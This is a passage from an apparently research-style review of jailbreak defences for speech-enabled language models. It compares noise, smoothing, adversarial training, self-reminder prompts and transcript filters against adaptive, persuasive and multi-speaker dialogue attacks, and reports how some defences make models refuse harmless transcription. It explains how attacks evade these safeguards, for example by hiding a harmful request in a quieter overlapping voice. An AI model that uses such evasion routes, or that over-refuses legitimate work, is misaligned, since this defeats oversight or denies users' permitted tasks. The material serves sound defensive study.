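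The claim that patching stops up to 99% of attacks with negligible loss of usefulness combines results from two different systems. Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original recordings when they measured safety, but from denoised recordings when they measured usefulness. Only the second system could be deployed. The denoiser's 99.2% success at blocking attacks does not have this problem, because the denoiser worked only on the attacked recording. Patching also triples the amount of computation.

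Neither approach has an obvious way to deal with a second speaker. A denoiser is meant to remove noise and keep speech, including the second voice. Patching needs a harmless version of the same recording, which doesn't exist if the harm is in the conversation itself.

### Attackers who know the defence

Peri and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, on the Flan-T5 model that had first learned to transcribe speech, defended with noise at 24 decibels. It succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the attack that ignored the noise and 90.9% for the undefended model. They limited the number of attack steps and say a more persistent attacker could do better.

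The attacker did have to make the perturbation much stronger, on average 10 decibels below the speech instead of 60, which means 100,000 times as much energy. That helps the defender if the attacker wants to hide a signal in a recording that other people will hear, but not if the attacker uploads the recording and nobody else listens to it. The voices in a multi-speaker attack are audible anyway, so the attacker loses nothing by being loud.

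*SPIRIT* has no comparable test. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that they don't need to test weaker attackers separately because their attacker, with full access to the model, is so strong. But they computed the perturbations against the undefended model and then tried the defences on the same recordings. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could include it when computing the perturbations.

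Some of the Amazon researchers later tried retraining instead of noise. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse the requests used in the attacks. They alternated between four hours of harmful speech with perturbations and 150 hours of harmless questions. Synthetic voices read the questions, apparently with one voice per recording.

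They then computed new attacks against each finished model, so the attacker had access to the defended system. On 66 harmful questions, the larger model, based on Flan-T5 XL, gave unsafe answers 51.5% of the time after ordinary safety training and 28.8% after adversarial training. For a smaller model, the rate was 92.4% after ordinary safety training. Adversarial training lowered it to 80.3% with the full 150 hours of harmless questions and to 66.7% with a random selection of 50 hours.

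The true rates are probably higher, because the language model that judged the answers caught only 65% of those that human annotators had marked as unsafe. If it flagged no safe answers as unsafe, the true rate behind the reported 28.8% would be about 44%. It is unclear how much the defence reduces helpfulness in ordinary use, because Alexos and colleagues give no helpfulness score for harmless questions. They do report that 86% of the larger model's answers to the attacked questions were relevant, up from 83% with ordinary safety training.

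### Noise in a codec's latent space

Shamsaie and Modarressi compared several of these defences under adaptive attack on their full-duplex speech model, which listens and speaks at the same time. A codec converts each slice of sound into a vector, then rounds it to the nearest entries in a set of codebooks, which are fixed lists of vectors. The model receives the resulting codes.

Their method, psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing, adds noise to the vectors before the rounding:

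$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t + \sigma\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma(z_t))$$

Here $z_t$ is the vector for one slice of sound, σ sets the overall strength of the noise, and the matrix Σ determines its shape. The researchers choose Σ by measuring how ordinary speech varies around each entry in the first codebook, so the noise is stronger in directions where speech normally varies more. The codec then rounds the noisy vector, so the model still receives valid codes.

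During training, they also add noise to the waveform, shaped to follow the masking threshold, the level below which the speech hides other sounds from a listener. Their attacks stay under the same threshold. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{post}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting the next piece of the conversation. The second measures how much the noisy codes change the model's predictions, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The noise is added only during training, so the deployed model responds as quickly as before.

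The table shows attack success rates in per cent. A hijack forces the model to give a response the attacker chose, and a mute attack silences it. The jailbreaks use 520 harmful spoken requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether hijacks and jailbreaks succeeded, and mute attacks were scored with a simple measurement of the attacked model's audio activity.

| Defence | Hijack | Mute | Jailbreak | Speech quality without an attack (1 to 5) |
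|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 3.91 |
| Denoiser | 53.7 | 49.2 | 44.6 | 3.84 |
| Training with plain Gaussian noise | 41.5 | 39.8 | 33.0 | 3.78 |
| Random smoothing of the input | 28.9 | 26.1 | 24.4 | 3.62 |
| Adversarial training | 19.4 | 17.2 | 15.8 | 3.70 |
| Latent smoothing, deployed version | 8.3 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 3.82 |

The denoiser left a jailbreak rate of 44.6% here. *SPIRIT* used a different denoiser and model, but this result is a good reason not to rely on its 0.8% figure, which came from a test without an adaptive attacker. Random smoothing of the input cut the jailbreak rate by about two thirds, but it caused the largest loss of speech quality in the table and made the model worse at taking turns in conversation.

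The certificate applies to a second version, which takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies. It keeps the shape of the noise fixed because the proof by Cohen and colleagues requires it to be the same before and after the attacker's change. This version certified 47.0% of decisions against changes of size 0.5 in the latent vectors, compared with 31.5% for smoothing the input.

Measured in the audio itself, the certificate's limit is about 26 decibels below the masking threshold. This figure is approximate because it relies on an estimate of how strongly the codec reacts to changes in the sound. Every attack tested falls outside this limit, so the certificate does not guarantee the 8.3% hijack rate, and a better attack could raise it.

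Shamsaie and Modarressi trained on conversations between two people, but with each person on a separate channel. The only other voices in their attack tests were background babble in simulated rooms. In a medium-sized room, the babble lowered the hijack rate against the undefended model from 46.3% to 29.4%, disrupting the faint perturbation as noise would. They did not test a second speaker whose words carried the harmful content. They also did not report how often the defended model refused harmless requests, so some of the fall in jailbreaks could come from the model refusing more often in general.

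### Attacks without a perturbation

Noise can also help against some attacks that contain no optimised signal. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) used a speech synthesiser to read each harmful request in six styles, such as panicked, angry or whispering, without changing the words. Each recording had one voice. They counted an attack as successful if a majority of three automatic judges rated Qwen2-Audio's answer to at least one of the six versions as harmful.

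A small pilot tested noise flooding and an audio version of *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which adds noise to the input and combines the resulting answers by clustering them. Grouping similar answers is another way to find a majority when their wording differs.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | Not given | Not given |
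| Noise flooding at 20 dB | 14.7 | 8.4 | 50 ms |
| *SmoothGuard*, adapted to audio | 9.5 | 4.0 | 420 ms |

The attack test used 95 requests, and the over-refusal test used 500 harmless recordings of emotional speech. Qian and Li warn that the defended rows, which come from separate test runs, are "descriptive pilot evidence only". The paper gives exact counts only for the undefended model, which failed on 44 of the 95 requests. The two defended rates match 14 and 9 successful attacks, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference in over-refusal is more convincing and fits how voting works, since a majority vote filters out occasional refusals. But without an over-refusal figure for the undefended model, we can't tell how many of the refusals the defences caused.

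Both defences seem to have helped without changing the words, possibly because Qwen2-Audio already refuses most of these requests in an ordinary voice. The neutral recordings succeeded for only 4 of the 95 requests, so noise may help by hiding some of the emotion that weakens the refusals. SACRED-Bench's dialogues are a harder case because Qwen2-Audio fails on nearly all of them when synthetic speakers talk normally.

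None of the experiments in this section tested a noise defence on overlapped speech or a dialogue attack. Qian and Li also ran an attack based on SACRED-Bench, which succeeded for 36 of the 95 requests against undefended Qwen2-Audio, but they report no result for this attack against a defended model.

The best available comparison is the audit of text defences by Pratap and colleagues, because the harm in its prompts also comes from their meaning. Across six open models, the average attack success rate was 13.33% without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM using ten copies of each prompt. Four of the models refused every prompt without the defence, and three of those four still did with it.

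Of the other two models, Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 49%, which could be chance, and Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. That was the largest rise among 30 combinations of model and defence, so it may be partly luck. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the vote mostly reproduces what the model would have done without it.

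## Self-reminder prompts: telling the model to answer responsibly

A self-reminder is a prompt that tells the model to answer responsibly. It doesn't alter the recording or require extra runs of the model. In tests with one speaker per recording, self-reminders stopped some persuasive requests that got past defences that alter the audio. The reminders also seem to have made one model refuse to transcribe harmless audiobooks.

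### The reminder and its relatives

Xie and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and tested it on ChatGPT. The developer puts an instruction to behave responsibly before the user's request and repeats it afterwards, so it is the last thing the model processes before answering.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted the self-reminder wording for audio in *ALMGuard*. Before the user's turn, they tell the model that it "should be a responsible AI and should not generate harmful or misleading content", then ask it to process the user's input safely and ethically. They repeat the first instruction after the turn.

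Two other defences closely resemble the self-reminder. A defensive system prompt comes only before the request and is usually longer, with a list of topics to avoid and advice on how to refuse. Researchers have tried one such prompt, from the JailbreakBench test suite, against dialogue attacks. An in-context defence gives the model a few typed exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. Wei and colleagues proposed it in 2023, in the same paper as an opposite attack that shows the model examples of compliance. Jin and colleagues used two examples of refusals, both about hacking.

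All three can make the model apply its safety training more often, but a reminder probably won't make it recognise a kind of harm it never learned to recognise in training.

Recent results on text suggest that the self-reminder's effectiveness depends heavily on the form of the attack. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested it on three diffusion language models, which fill in many masked words in parallel instead of generating text from left to right. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

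| Attack | LLaDA-8B: none / reminder | LLaDA 1.5: none / reminder | Dream-7B: none / reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine attacks | 63.3 / 28.4 | 61.1 / 26.6 | 44.3 / 13.9 |
| Harmful request nested in a harmless-looking context | 100.0 / 50.6 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 100.0 / 8.9 |
| Text with gaps for the model to fill | 97.1 / 94.9 | 97.1 / 95.4 | 94.3 / 89.1 |

Of these attacks, the nested request is the most similar to a dialogue attack, because both hide harmful content inside something that looks innocent. The reminder worked very well on Dream-7B, but half of the attacks still succeeded on the other two models. The reminder hardly affected the attack with gaps, which exploits the way diffusion models generate text and has no direct equivalent in speech.

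### Where the text goes when the request is sound

Because the model processes sound and words as one sequence, a developer can place text on both sides of a recording. Jin and colleagues put their reminder before and after the user's whole turn, which can contain both a recording and a typed question.

The developer can't easily put the reminder inside the recording, for example between the first speaker's sentence and the second speaker's reply. That would require splitting the audio, and when speakers overlap there may be nowhere to split it. The reminder therefore applies to the whole turn, and the model has to work out which words it concerns.

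Some models don't accept a written system prompt. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, could not use their defence on DiVA, an open audio language model, for this reason. If such a model accepts typed questions, the developer can attach the reminder to those instead, but the reminder then appears in the same turn as the attacker's text.

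### Results on single spoken requests

Jin and colleagues started from 520 harmful requests and had a speech synthesiser read them out, with no second speaker. They tested four open models against six attacks. A language model trained for the purpose judged whether each attack succeeded.

Besides the two text defences, they tested downsampling, which lowers the recording's sampling rate and then restores it. Like noise, this disturbs fine detail in the signal but leaves the words intelligible.

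Three of the attacks use optimised sound. Two add a segment before or after the request, and the third adds a perturbation on top of it. These are the average attack success rates for the three, in per cent:

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 73.8 | 35.6 | 58.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama-Omni | 61.3 | 38.9 | 21.2 | 43.0 |
| Lyra-Base | 39.0 | 21.8 | 8.8 | 30.2 |
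| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 7.5 |

A text reminder helps against an attack on the audio signal, probably in part because the attacker computed the sound for one exact sequence of inputs, which any added text changes.

An adaptive test on Llama-Omni supports this explanation. One of the attacks originally succeeded 78.1% of the time against the undefended model, 46.2% against the self-reminder and 21.7% against the in-context defence. When Jin and colleagues recomputed the attack with the defence in place, it succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence in the table. Most of the apparent protection came from the attacker not knowing about the added text.

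Two other attacks are more relevant to multi-speaker audio because they work through meaning. One is PAIR, the source of the machine-written persuasive prompts in the SmoothLLM tests. The other, PAP, uses persuasion techniques from social science, and Jin and colleagues took 145 of its successful text prompts. A synthetic voice read out the prompts from both attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate for PAIR and then PAP, in per cent:

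| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 45.0 / 47.6 | 25.2 / 31.7 | 15.4 / 35.2 | 43.9 / 45.5 |
| Llama-Omni | 40.9 / 35.2 | 30.2 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 19.3 | 41.3 / 35.2 |
| Lyra-Base | 10.1 / 4.1 | 11.7 / 4.8 | 18.1 / 9.7 | 10.3 / 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.4 / 77.9 | 46.2 / 75.9 | 47.6 / 65.5 | 48.2 / 85.5 |

Downsampling had almost no effect here, except that it lowered PAIR's success against Qwen2.5-Omni. The text defences did better, but their effects varied. The self-reminder cut the success of both attacks on Qwen2-Audio by a third or more, but it stopped only about three of the 145 PAP recordings on Qwen2.5-Omni, which could easily be chance.

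On Lyra-Base, the in-context defence raised PAIR's success rate from 10.1% to 18.1%, too large a change to attribute to chance if the test included all 520 requests. Jin and colleagues note that this model is very sensitive to its prompt context, which may be why the defence's examples made the attack more successful.

The sixth attack puts typed examples of compliance before the spoken request. Across the four models, it succeeded 18.3% of the time without a defence, 9.0% with the self-reminder and 2.3% with the in-context defence. Examples of refusal seem to work well against examples of compliance, but both were given as text here, whereas a dialogue attack puts the harmful material in the audio.

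Across all six attacks, the average success rate fell from 41.6% to 25.3% with the self-reminder, 21.6% with the in-context defence and 28.3% with downsampling. *ALMGuard*'s own method adds the same precomputed perturbation to every recording's spectrogram. The perturbation is designed to make the model refuse harmful requests and is confined to frequency bands that matter little for understanding speech. This method lowered the average to 14.6%, but PAP still succeeded 36.0% of the time, about as often as with the self-reminder.

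### German and Italian

Roh and colleagues tested a defensive text prompt on spoken requests in German and Italian with added reverberation. Each recording contained a single synthetic voice, and they translated the prompt into the language of the recording. They call the method in-context learning, but the prompt contains both three example refusals and an explanation of which topics are harmful and how to refuse politely. It therefore combines an in-context defence with a defensive system prompt, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

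The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge:

| Model | German: none / defence | Italian: none / defence |
|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON | 44.71 / 30.48 | 31.25 / 18.75 |
| Ultravox | 47.79 / 30.38 | 39.33 / 19.42 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.79 / 52.31 | 50.19 / 44.33 |
| MiniCPM-o | 22.88 / 25.38 | 47.12 / 48.08 |

(In the text of the paper, Qwen2-Audio's improvement in Italian is 19.91 points, but the results table shows that this figure belongs to Ultravox.)

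Ultravox and MERaLiON improved considerably, while Qwen2-Audio improved only slightly. MiniCPM-o got a little worse in both languages, though the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Even after the largest improvement, about one attack in five succeeded.

The reverberation made the speech so hard to follow that Whisper, the speech recogniser whose technology all of these models use in some form, got roughly a third of the words wrong in both languages. A reminder doesn't improve speech recognition, so it can't help when the model misses the words that make a request harmful. A second person talking over the first could also cause the model to miss those words.

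Roh and colleagues did not test the defence in English, the language in which the undefended models did best. They also did not report how many harmless questions the defended models refused.

### Why harmless requests suffer

Jin and colleagues did measure the effect on ordinary use. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, scored the answers to 800 harmless speech tasks from 1 to 10:

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence | Downsampling |
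|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.25 | 5.64 | 6.16 | 5.85 |
| Llama-Omni | 4.95 | 4.50 | 3.41 | 4.93 |
| Lyra-Base | 2.81 | 2.91 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.26 | 7.49 | 7.71 | 7.28 |

On Llama-Omni, the in-context defence was the most effective of the three against attacks but also by far the most damaging to normal answers. Some of its success may come from the model giving worse answers to everything. On Qwen2.5-Omni, both text defences slightly improved the scores.

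The defences can also make transcription worse, which these scores don't show. Jin and colleagues asked two of the models to transcribe 500 audiobook clips. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 6.85% to 33.12% with the self-reminder and to 15.83% with the in-context defence, while Lyra-Base's barely changed. Jin and colleagues suspect that Qwen2-Audio was refusing to transcribe harmless speech. If each refusal counts as a completely wrong transcript, it must have refused about 28% of the clips with the self-reminder and 10% with the in-context defence. These estimates are rough, but refusals at those rates would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to transcribe meetings.

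A general reminder contains no information about the specific request, so it makes the model more cautious about all requests, as if the developer had lowered the threshold for refusal.

Imagine that a model gives every request a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and refuses anything above 0.7. The reminder lowers this threshold to 0.5. The scores are invented:

| Request | Score | Without reminder | With reminder |
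|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for help with a crime | 0.9 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Persuasive version of the same request | 0.6 | Answers | Refuses |
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | 0.55 | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless typed question that refers to a harmful dialogue | 0.1 | Answers | Answers |

Real models don't have a single score like this, and a reminder may also lead a model to examine a request more carefully. But the example shows how a harmless question with an alarming word can be closer to the threshold than a dialogue attack is. Hazimeh and colleagues found that refusals of such prompts rose on two of their three models, from 12% to 21% and from 10% to 21%.

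The 0.1 score in the last row is based on the assumption that the model judges the typed question without the conversation. Whether a reminder can stop a dialogue attack depends largely on whether that assumption is true.

### A dialogue attack with a reminder in place

Suppose two flatmates are talking in a recording. One still has her laptop but wants the insurance money for it. The other suggests reporting it stolen and describes what the claim could say. The person who uploads the recording types, "Please draft the letter they are talking about." The system prompt contains the self-reminder.

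To refuse for the right reason, the model has to do four things:

1. Follow the conversation well enough to know that the laptop was never stolen.
2. Connect "the letter they are talking about" with the false claim.
3. Recognise that writing the letter would help with fraud, although the typed sentence is an ordinary request for help with a letter.
4. Apply the instruction about responsible behaviour to this combined request.

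The reminder directly supports only the last step, though it may also encourage the third. If the model loses track of the conversation or treats the typed sentence as the whole request, it can still write the letter while following the reminder as it interprets it.

Jin and colleagues' reminder adds to the confusion by mentioning "the user's input". Three people are involved here and only one is typing, so "input" could mean the typed sentence, the recording or both. The flatmate who suggests the fraud isn't asking the model for anything, so an instruction about handling requests doesn't clearly apply to her.

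Suppose an investigator at the insurance company uploads the same recording and types, "Please summarise what they are planning." This request is legitimate, but a reminder that makes the model cautious about any recording of fraud would block it along with the fraudster's, and the recording alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

A developer could write a more specific reminder, such as "Judge the typed question together with everything any speaker says, and refuse if your answer would help someone carry out a harmful plan." This would make clear whose words count and still allow the investigator's summary. The model would still have to complete the first three steps by itself.

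Rules about particular speakers can also backfire, as they did when Llama-Omni 2 mostly stopped answering in the bystander test by Zhan and colleagues.

In-context examples have a related weakness. Jin and colleagues' two examples show a user openly asking for help with hacking, which looks nothing like a harmless typed question about a conversation. It would make more sense to show a model refusing to draft the flatmates' letter in one example and summarising the same conversation for the investigator in another. The second example matters because a prompt containing only refusals may teach the model to refuse legitimate requests too.

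Self-reminders can fail on overlapped speech for a different reason. In the yes-or-no test by Yang and colleagues, a one-word "yes" can count as a failure but hardly looks like harmful content, so a reminder not to generate harmful content is unlikely to make the model recheck the audio. The word "misleading" fits this mistake better, but only if the model detects that its answer is wrong.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

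A reminder might be most useful when a model detects a problem in the audio but does not act on it. Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because they put an instruction to consider the speaker, the delivery and the background before every item that tested reactions to voices and background sounds. The instruction did not specify what to listen for in a particular recording.

Even with this instruction, models often failed to act on audio cues they could recognise, including but not limited to the child in the background. The table shows how often two models recognised a cue when asked about it directly, how often they took it into account in their answers, and how often they did so when the researchers stated it in text. Taking a cue into account means that the model mentioned it and then warned the user or declined, except in the last situation, where it means that the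 model warned the user or withheld the answer because the setting was not private. Qwen3-Omni ran in its reasoning mode. All figures are percentages.

| Situation | Model | Recognised when asked | Took into account | Took into account when stated in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| The speaker's speech is slurred | Gemini-3-Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
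| | Qwen3-Omni | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| The speaker is angry | Gemini-3-Pro | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |
| Other people can overhear | Gemini-3-Pro | 91.5 | 94.3 | 100.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni | 77.0 | 50.3 | 72.0 |

Only the last situation in the table has more than one voice. A user asks about something private, such as a pregnancy or a layoff, while other people talk in the background. Gemini-3-Pro nearly always warned the user or held back, so models can react to a second voice under a general instruction of this kind. GPT-4o-Audio noticed the background speech 57.5% of the time but took it into account only 8.3% of the time.

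These figures don't show how much the instruction helped. Wang and colleagues assume that it makes their test easier, but they report no comparison with a test that omits it. In their test of overlapped speech, which used the same instruction, Kimi-Audio answered the hidden unsafe request in 5.1% of the English recordings, although it handled all of those requests safely when they were played alone.

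The instruction also differs from Jin and colleagues' self-reminder in that it asks the model to listen carefully and does not mention harm. A prompt that does both might work better than either, particularly for models that already recognise the problem. It is less promising for anger, because the models often failed to respond well even when they read that the speaker was angry.

The last column suggests a more direct remedy, which is to state the fact in text. This helped in every row, often a great deal. A fixed reminder can't contain facts about a recording the developer has never heard, but the system could get them by running the model twice. It would first ask about the recording, for example whether the speaker is a child, and then add the answer to the prompt as text.

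If recognition and response were independent, Gemini-3-Pro would react appropriately to a child's voice about 71% of the time (0.831 × 0.85) instead of 39.5%, and Qwen3-Omni about 53% instead of 18.5%. This is only an estimate, and it leaves out adults whom the model mistakes for children.

For the flatmates' recording, the first question would be what each speaker proposes and whether any of it is harmful. Adding the answer to the prompt would put a description of the false insurance claim next to the request for a letter. The model could still fail to refuse, and an attacker might also try to influence the first answer.

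## Transcribe-then-filter: judging the words after speech recognition

Transcribe-then-filter uses a text guard model that classifies a transcript of the audio, whereas a self-reminder relies on the audio language model itself to detect harm. When several people speak, the transcript may lack words the guard model needs. If their speech overlaps, the speech recogniser is more likely to fail than the guard model. A dialogue attack usually produces a good transcript, so the hard part is detecting the harm in it.

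### From recording to verdict

The basic version has five steps:

1. A speech recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper, transcribes the recording.
2. The system gives the transcript to a guard model, either alone or with the user's typed question.
3. The guard model scores how likely the text is to break a written safety policy.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold that the developer has chosen.
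5. If the score is above the threshold, the system blocks the request. Otherwise the request goes ahead.

Meta's Llama Guard series can serve as the guard. Yang and colleagues cite it as an example of a text classifier built around a policy.

As with a self-reminder, a lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests, for example from a crime novelist who dictates dialogue.

Over-refusal increases when a system runs several checks. If a guard wrongly flags 3% of harmless typed questions, 3% of harmless transcripts and 3% of harmless answers, and these errors are independent, the system blocks 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7% of harmless requests.

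### Three places for the filter

Papers and product guides use similar language for three designs that fail in different ways.

An input filter checks the transcript of the user's recording, but the audio language model still receives the recording, so any words the speech recogniser misses reach the model unchecked. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* documents one such filter, which sits between a voice app and OpenAI's servers. It forwards the audio unchanged and checks the transcript of each spoken turn before the model responds.

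An answer filter checks the model's answer before the user receives it. Written answers need no speech recognition, and voice models usually supply a transcript of their spoken answers, so overlapping speech in the user's recording doesn't affect what the guard can read. However, an answer can be harmful without looking harmful. For example, a guard that reads only the word "yes" can't detect that the model has approved a harmful recording for a five-year-old.

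The last design replaces the audio with its transcript, so the answering model never receives the recording. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* calls this a chained pipeline and suggests that developers can run policy checks before the text model responds. If the recogniser misses a harmful request, the model can't carry it out.

| Design | What the guard reads | What the answering model receives | If the recogniser misses a voice |
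|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Transcript of the recording | The recording | The model can still act on the missed words |
| Answer filter | The model's answer | The recording | The filter is unaffected |
| Replacement | Transcript of the recording | The transcript | The model never receives the missed words |

A developer can combine an input filter with an answer filter, and OpenAI did so in 2024.

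### What developers state about their products

According to the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its existing moderation model over transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT‑4o's spoken answers. It blocked the output if either transcript contained potentially harmful language, at least in certain high-severity categories.

This doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' explanation of why commercial models fail on SACRED-Bench. They blame safeguards that check only the text of the model's output, but OpenAI had described checks on the input as well. OpenAI's description focuses on ChatGPT, though, so GPT-4o may have had different protection when researchers used it through the API.

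OpenAI tested GPT-4o's refusals by turning its text safety tests into synthetic speech. The model avoided unsafe answers 100% of the time with audio and 99% with text, and it avoided over-refusal 91% of the time with audio and 89% with text. These results don't cover multi-speaker attacks. OpenAI warned that such tests may miss the effects of background noise and cross-talk, and reported anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe.

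The 2024 design may no longer apply. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers OpenAI's current default voice models, which listen and speak at the same time. The system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation. If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. OpenAI does not say whether these checks use transcripts, audio or both.

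OpenAI's Realtime models take audio directly, and a separate speech recogniser produces the transcript of what the user said. In its documentation for outside developers, OpenAI warns that this transcript "may diverge somewhat from the model's interpretation" and tells them to treat it as a rough guide. An input filter that uses the transcript may therefore judge different words from the ones the model acts on.

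A transcript can differ greatly from what the model understands. In *Gemini Live API*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user describes telling a Gemini voice model, "My wifi doesn't work." The transcript read, "My wife isn't well," but the model responded correctly to the wifi problem. This is one user's report about a single speaker. The same kind of error could turn a harmful request into a harmless sentence that passes the filter while the model still receives the original audio.

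One way to narrow the gap is to have the voice model write the transcript itself. OpenAI has published instructions for doing this with a second, text-only request that uses the whole conversation as context. This might help with overlapped speech, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could describe both voices in most of SACRED-Bench's overlapped recordings. But the filter would then depend partly on the model it is supposed to guard.

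### When people talk at once

An ordinary recogniser writes a single stream of text, even if the recording contains two streams of speech. Suppose one person says, "I'd book the early train, it's cheaper," while another says, "Just tell them the laptop was stolen." These are some invented examples of what could go wrong:

| Error | Transcript |
|---|---|
| The recogniser follows the louder voice | I'd book the early train, it's cheaper. |
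| It drops words from both voices | I'd book the laptop, it's cheaper. |
| It merges the two sentences | I'd just tell them the early train was cheaper. |

None of these would give a guard model anything to block. The first error is especially useful to an attacker, who can choose which voice is louder. In SACRED-Bench's overlapped recordings, the harmful voice is less prominent.

A transcript without speaker labels also doesn't show who said what. If one person asks, "Should I report it stolen?" and the other replies, "No, that's fraud," the guard may treat the exchange as one person's words. The transcript also omits tone of voice and non-speech sounds, so a sarcastic "great idea" looks sincere and a scream may be missing entirely.

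Speech recognition can become extremely poor in a crowded room. In *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) present MCoRec, a test in the ninth CHiME speech-recognition challenge. They recorded 150 sessions of about six minutes each, with up to eight people sitting around a table and holding up to four conversations at once. A camera in the middle of the table filmed everyone and recorded the sound with its built-in microphone. Speech overlap reached 100% at the extreme, and the audio-only baseline systems had word error rates above 100%.

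An error rate can pass 100% because of how the researchers calculate it for each speaker:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S+D+I}{W}$$

*S* is the number of words the system got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *W* the number the speaker said. Since nothing limits the number of added words, the total errors can exceed *W*. If a speaker says ten words and the system gets nine right and one wrong, but also attributes twelve of a neighbour's words to her, the error rate is (1 + 0 + 12) / 10 = 130%.

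That transcript could still be very useful to a guard model. It contains nine of the speaker's ten words, and the guard should check the neighbour's words too. MCoRec penalises the system for assigning those words to the wrong person, which matters less to a filter that blocks the whole recording. An error rate above 100% therefore doesn't mean that a filter would miss everything. Nguyen and colleagues found that most errors in the audio-visual systems they analysed were added words, but they did not report how many of those words came from another speaker.

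MCoRec is also much harder than a recording of two people made for an attack. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues say word error rates are still above 20% for natural conversations with overlapping speech, despite many attempts to make recognisers more robust. Video helps a great deal because the system can follow each speaker's lips, but it isn't available if the user uploads only sound. The best ready-made system that used video had an error rate of 55.36% on the development set, and further training on MCoRec lowered the rate to 49.90% for a system of the same type.

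A more practical option for audio is speech separation, which splits the recording into one track per voice so that the recogniser can transcribe each one. For safety, the system has to keep every track. The pipeline that Zhan and colleagues tested kept only the main voice, which is sensible for protecting a bystander's privacy but could miss a request hidden in another voice. Separation can leave fragments of one voice in another's track, and running the recogniser several times takes more computation.

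### When the words are clear but the harm is not

In a dialogue attack, speakers take turns, so speech recognition is easier. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested two sizes of Whisper on synthetic dialogues without overlap. The large version had a word error rate of 1.45% on harmless turns and 1.95% on unsafe ones. The small version's rates were 3.01% and 5.27%.

A guard model would therefore have nearly all of the flatmates' words. But if it checks the typed question and the transcript separately, it may still pass both. "Please draft the letter they are talking about" is harmless by itself, and the transcript contains a plan for fraud but no request to the model. Yang and colleagues deliberately removed the phrasing that marks the original text as an instruction when they made their dialogues. Many services also have to accept recordings, such as interviews, podcasts and evidence,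 in which people discuss crimes.

A stricter check of the transcript doesn't solve the problem, because the insurance investigator uploads the same recording to ask for a summary:

| What the guard checks | Request for the letter | Request for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question only | Passes | Passes |
| Question and transcript separately, lenient | Passes | Passes |
| Question and transcript separately, strict | Blocked | Blocked |
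| Question and transcript together | Can be blocked | Can pass |

No rule for combining the separate verdicts can do better than this, because both typed questions pass and the transcripts are identical. The system can tell the fraudster from the investigator only if the guard checks the question and the transcript together.

To do this, the developer can put both into one input, label each part, and ask whether a helpful answer would assist a harmful plan. An answer filter needs the same context, because the finished letter would report a stolen laptop and only the conversation shows that the report is false. Yang and colleagues also argue for judging the parts together, but their guard model takes the recording instead of a transcript.

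Speaker labels make joint judgement easier. They show whether one person proposed the fraud and the other objected, and they let the guard identify what "the second speaker's idea" refers to in a typed question. OpenAI's *Realtime* documentation lists a transcription model that adds these labels, gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize. OpenAI has announced that it will shut this model down on 26 February 2027.

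If a recording contains several conversations, it also helps to know who is talking to whom. The baseline method by Nguyen and colleagues relies on the fact that people in the same conversation usually take turns, while people in different conversations often speak at the same time. It gives each pair of speakers the score

$$\text{score} = 1-\frac{\text{time both speak at once}}{\text{total time at least one of them speaks}}$$

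and groups speakers with high scores. The method scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how accurately it paired people in the same conversation, though it used video to detect who was speaking. A guard could then judge each conversation by itself, without unrelated talk in between. Neither grouping nor speaker labels can restore words that the recogniser missed.

### How errors at the two stages combine

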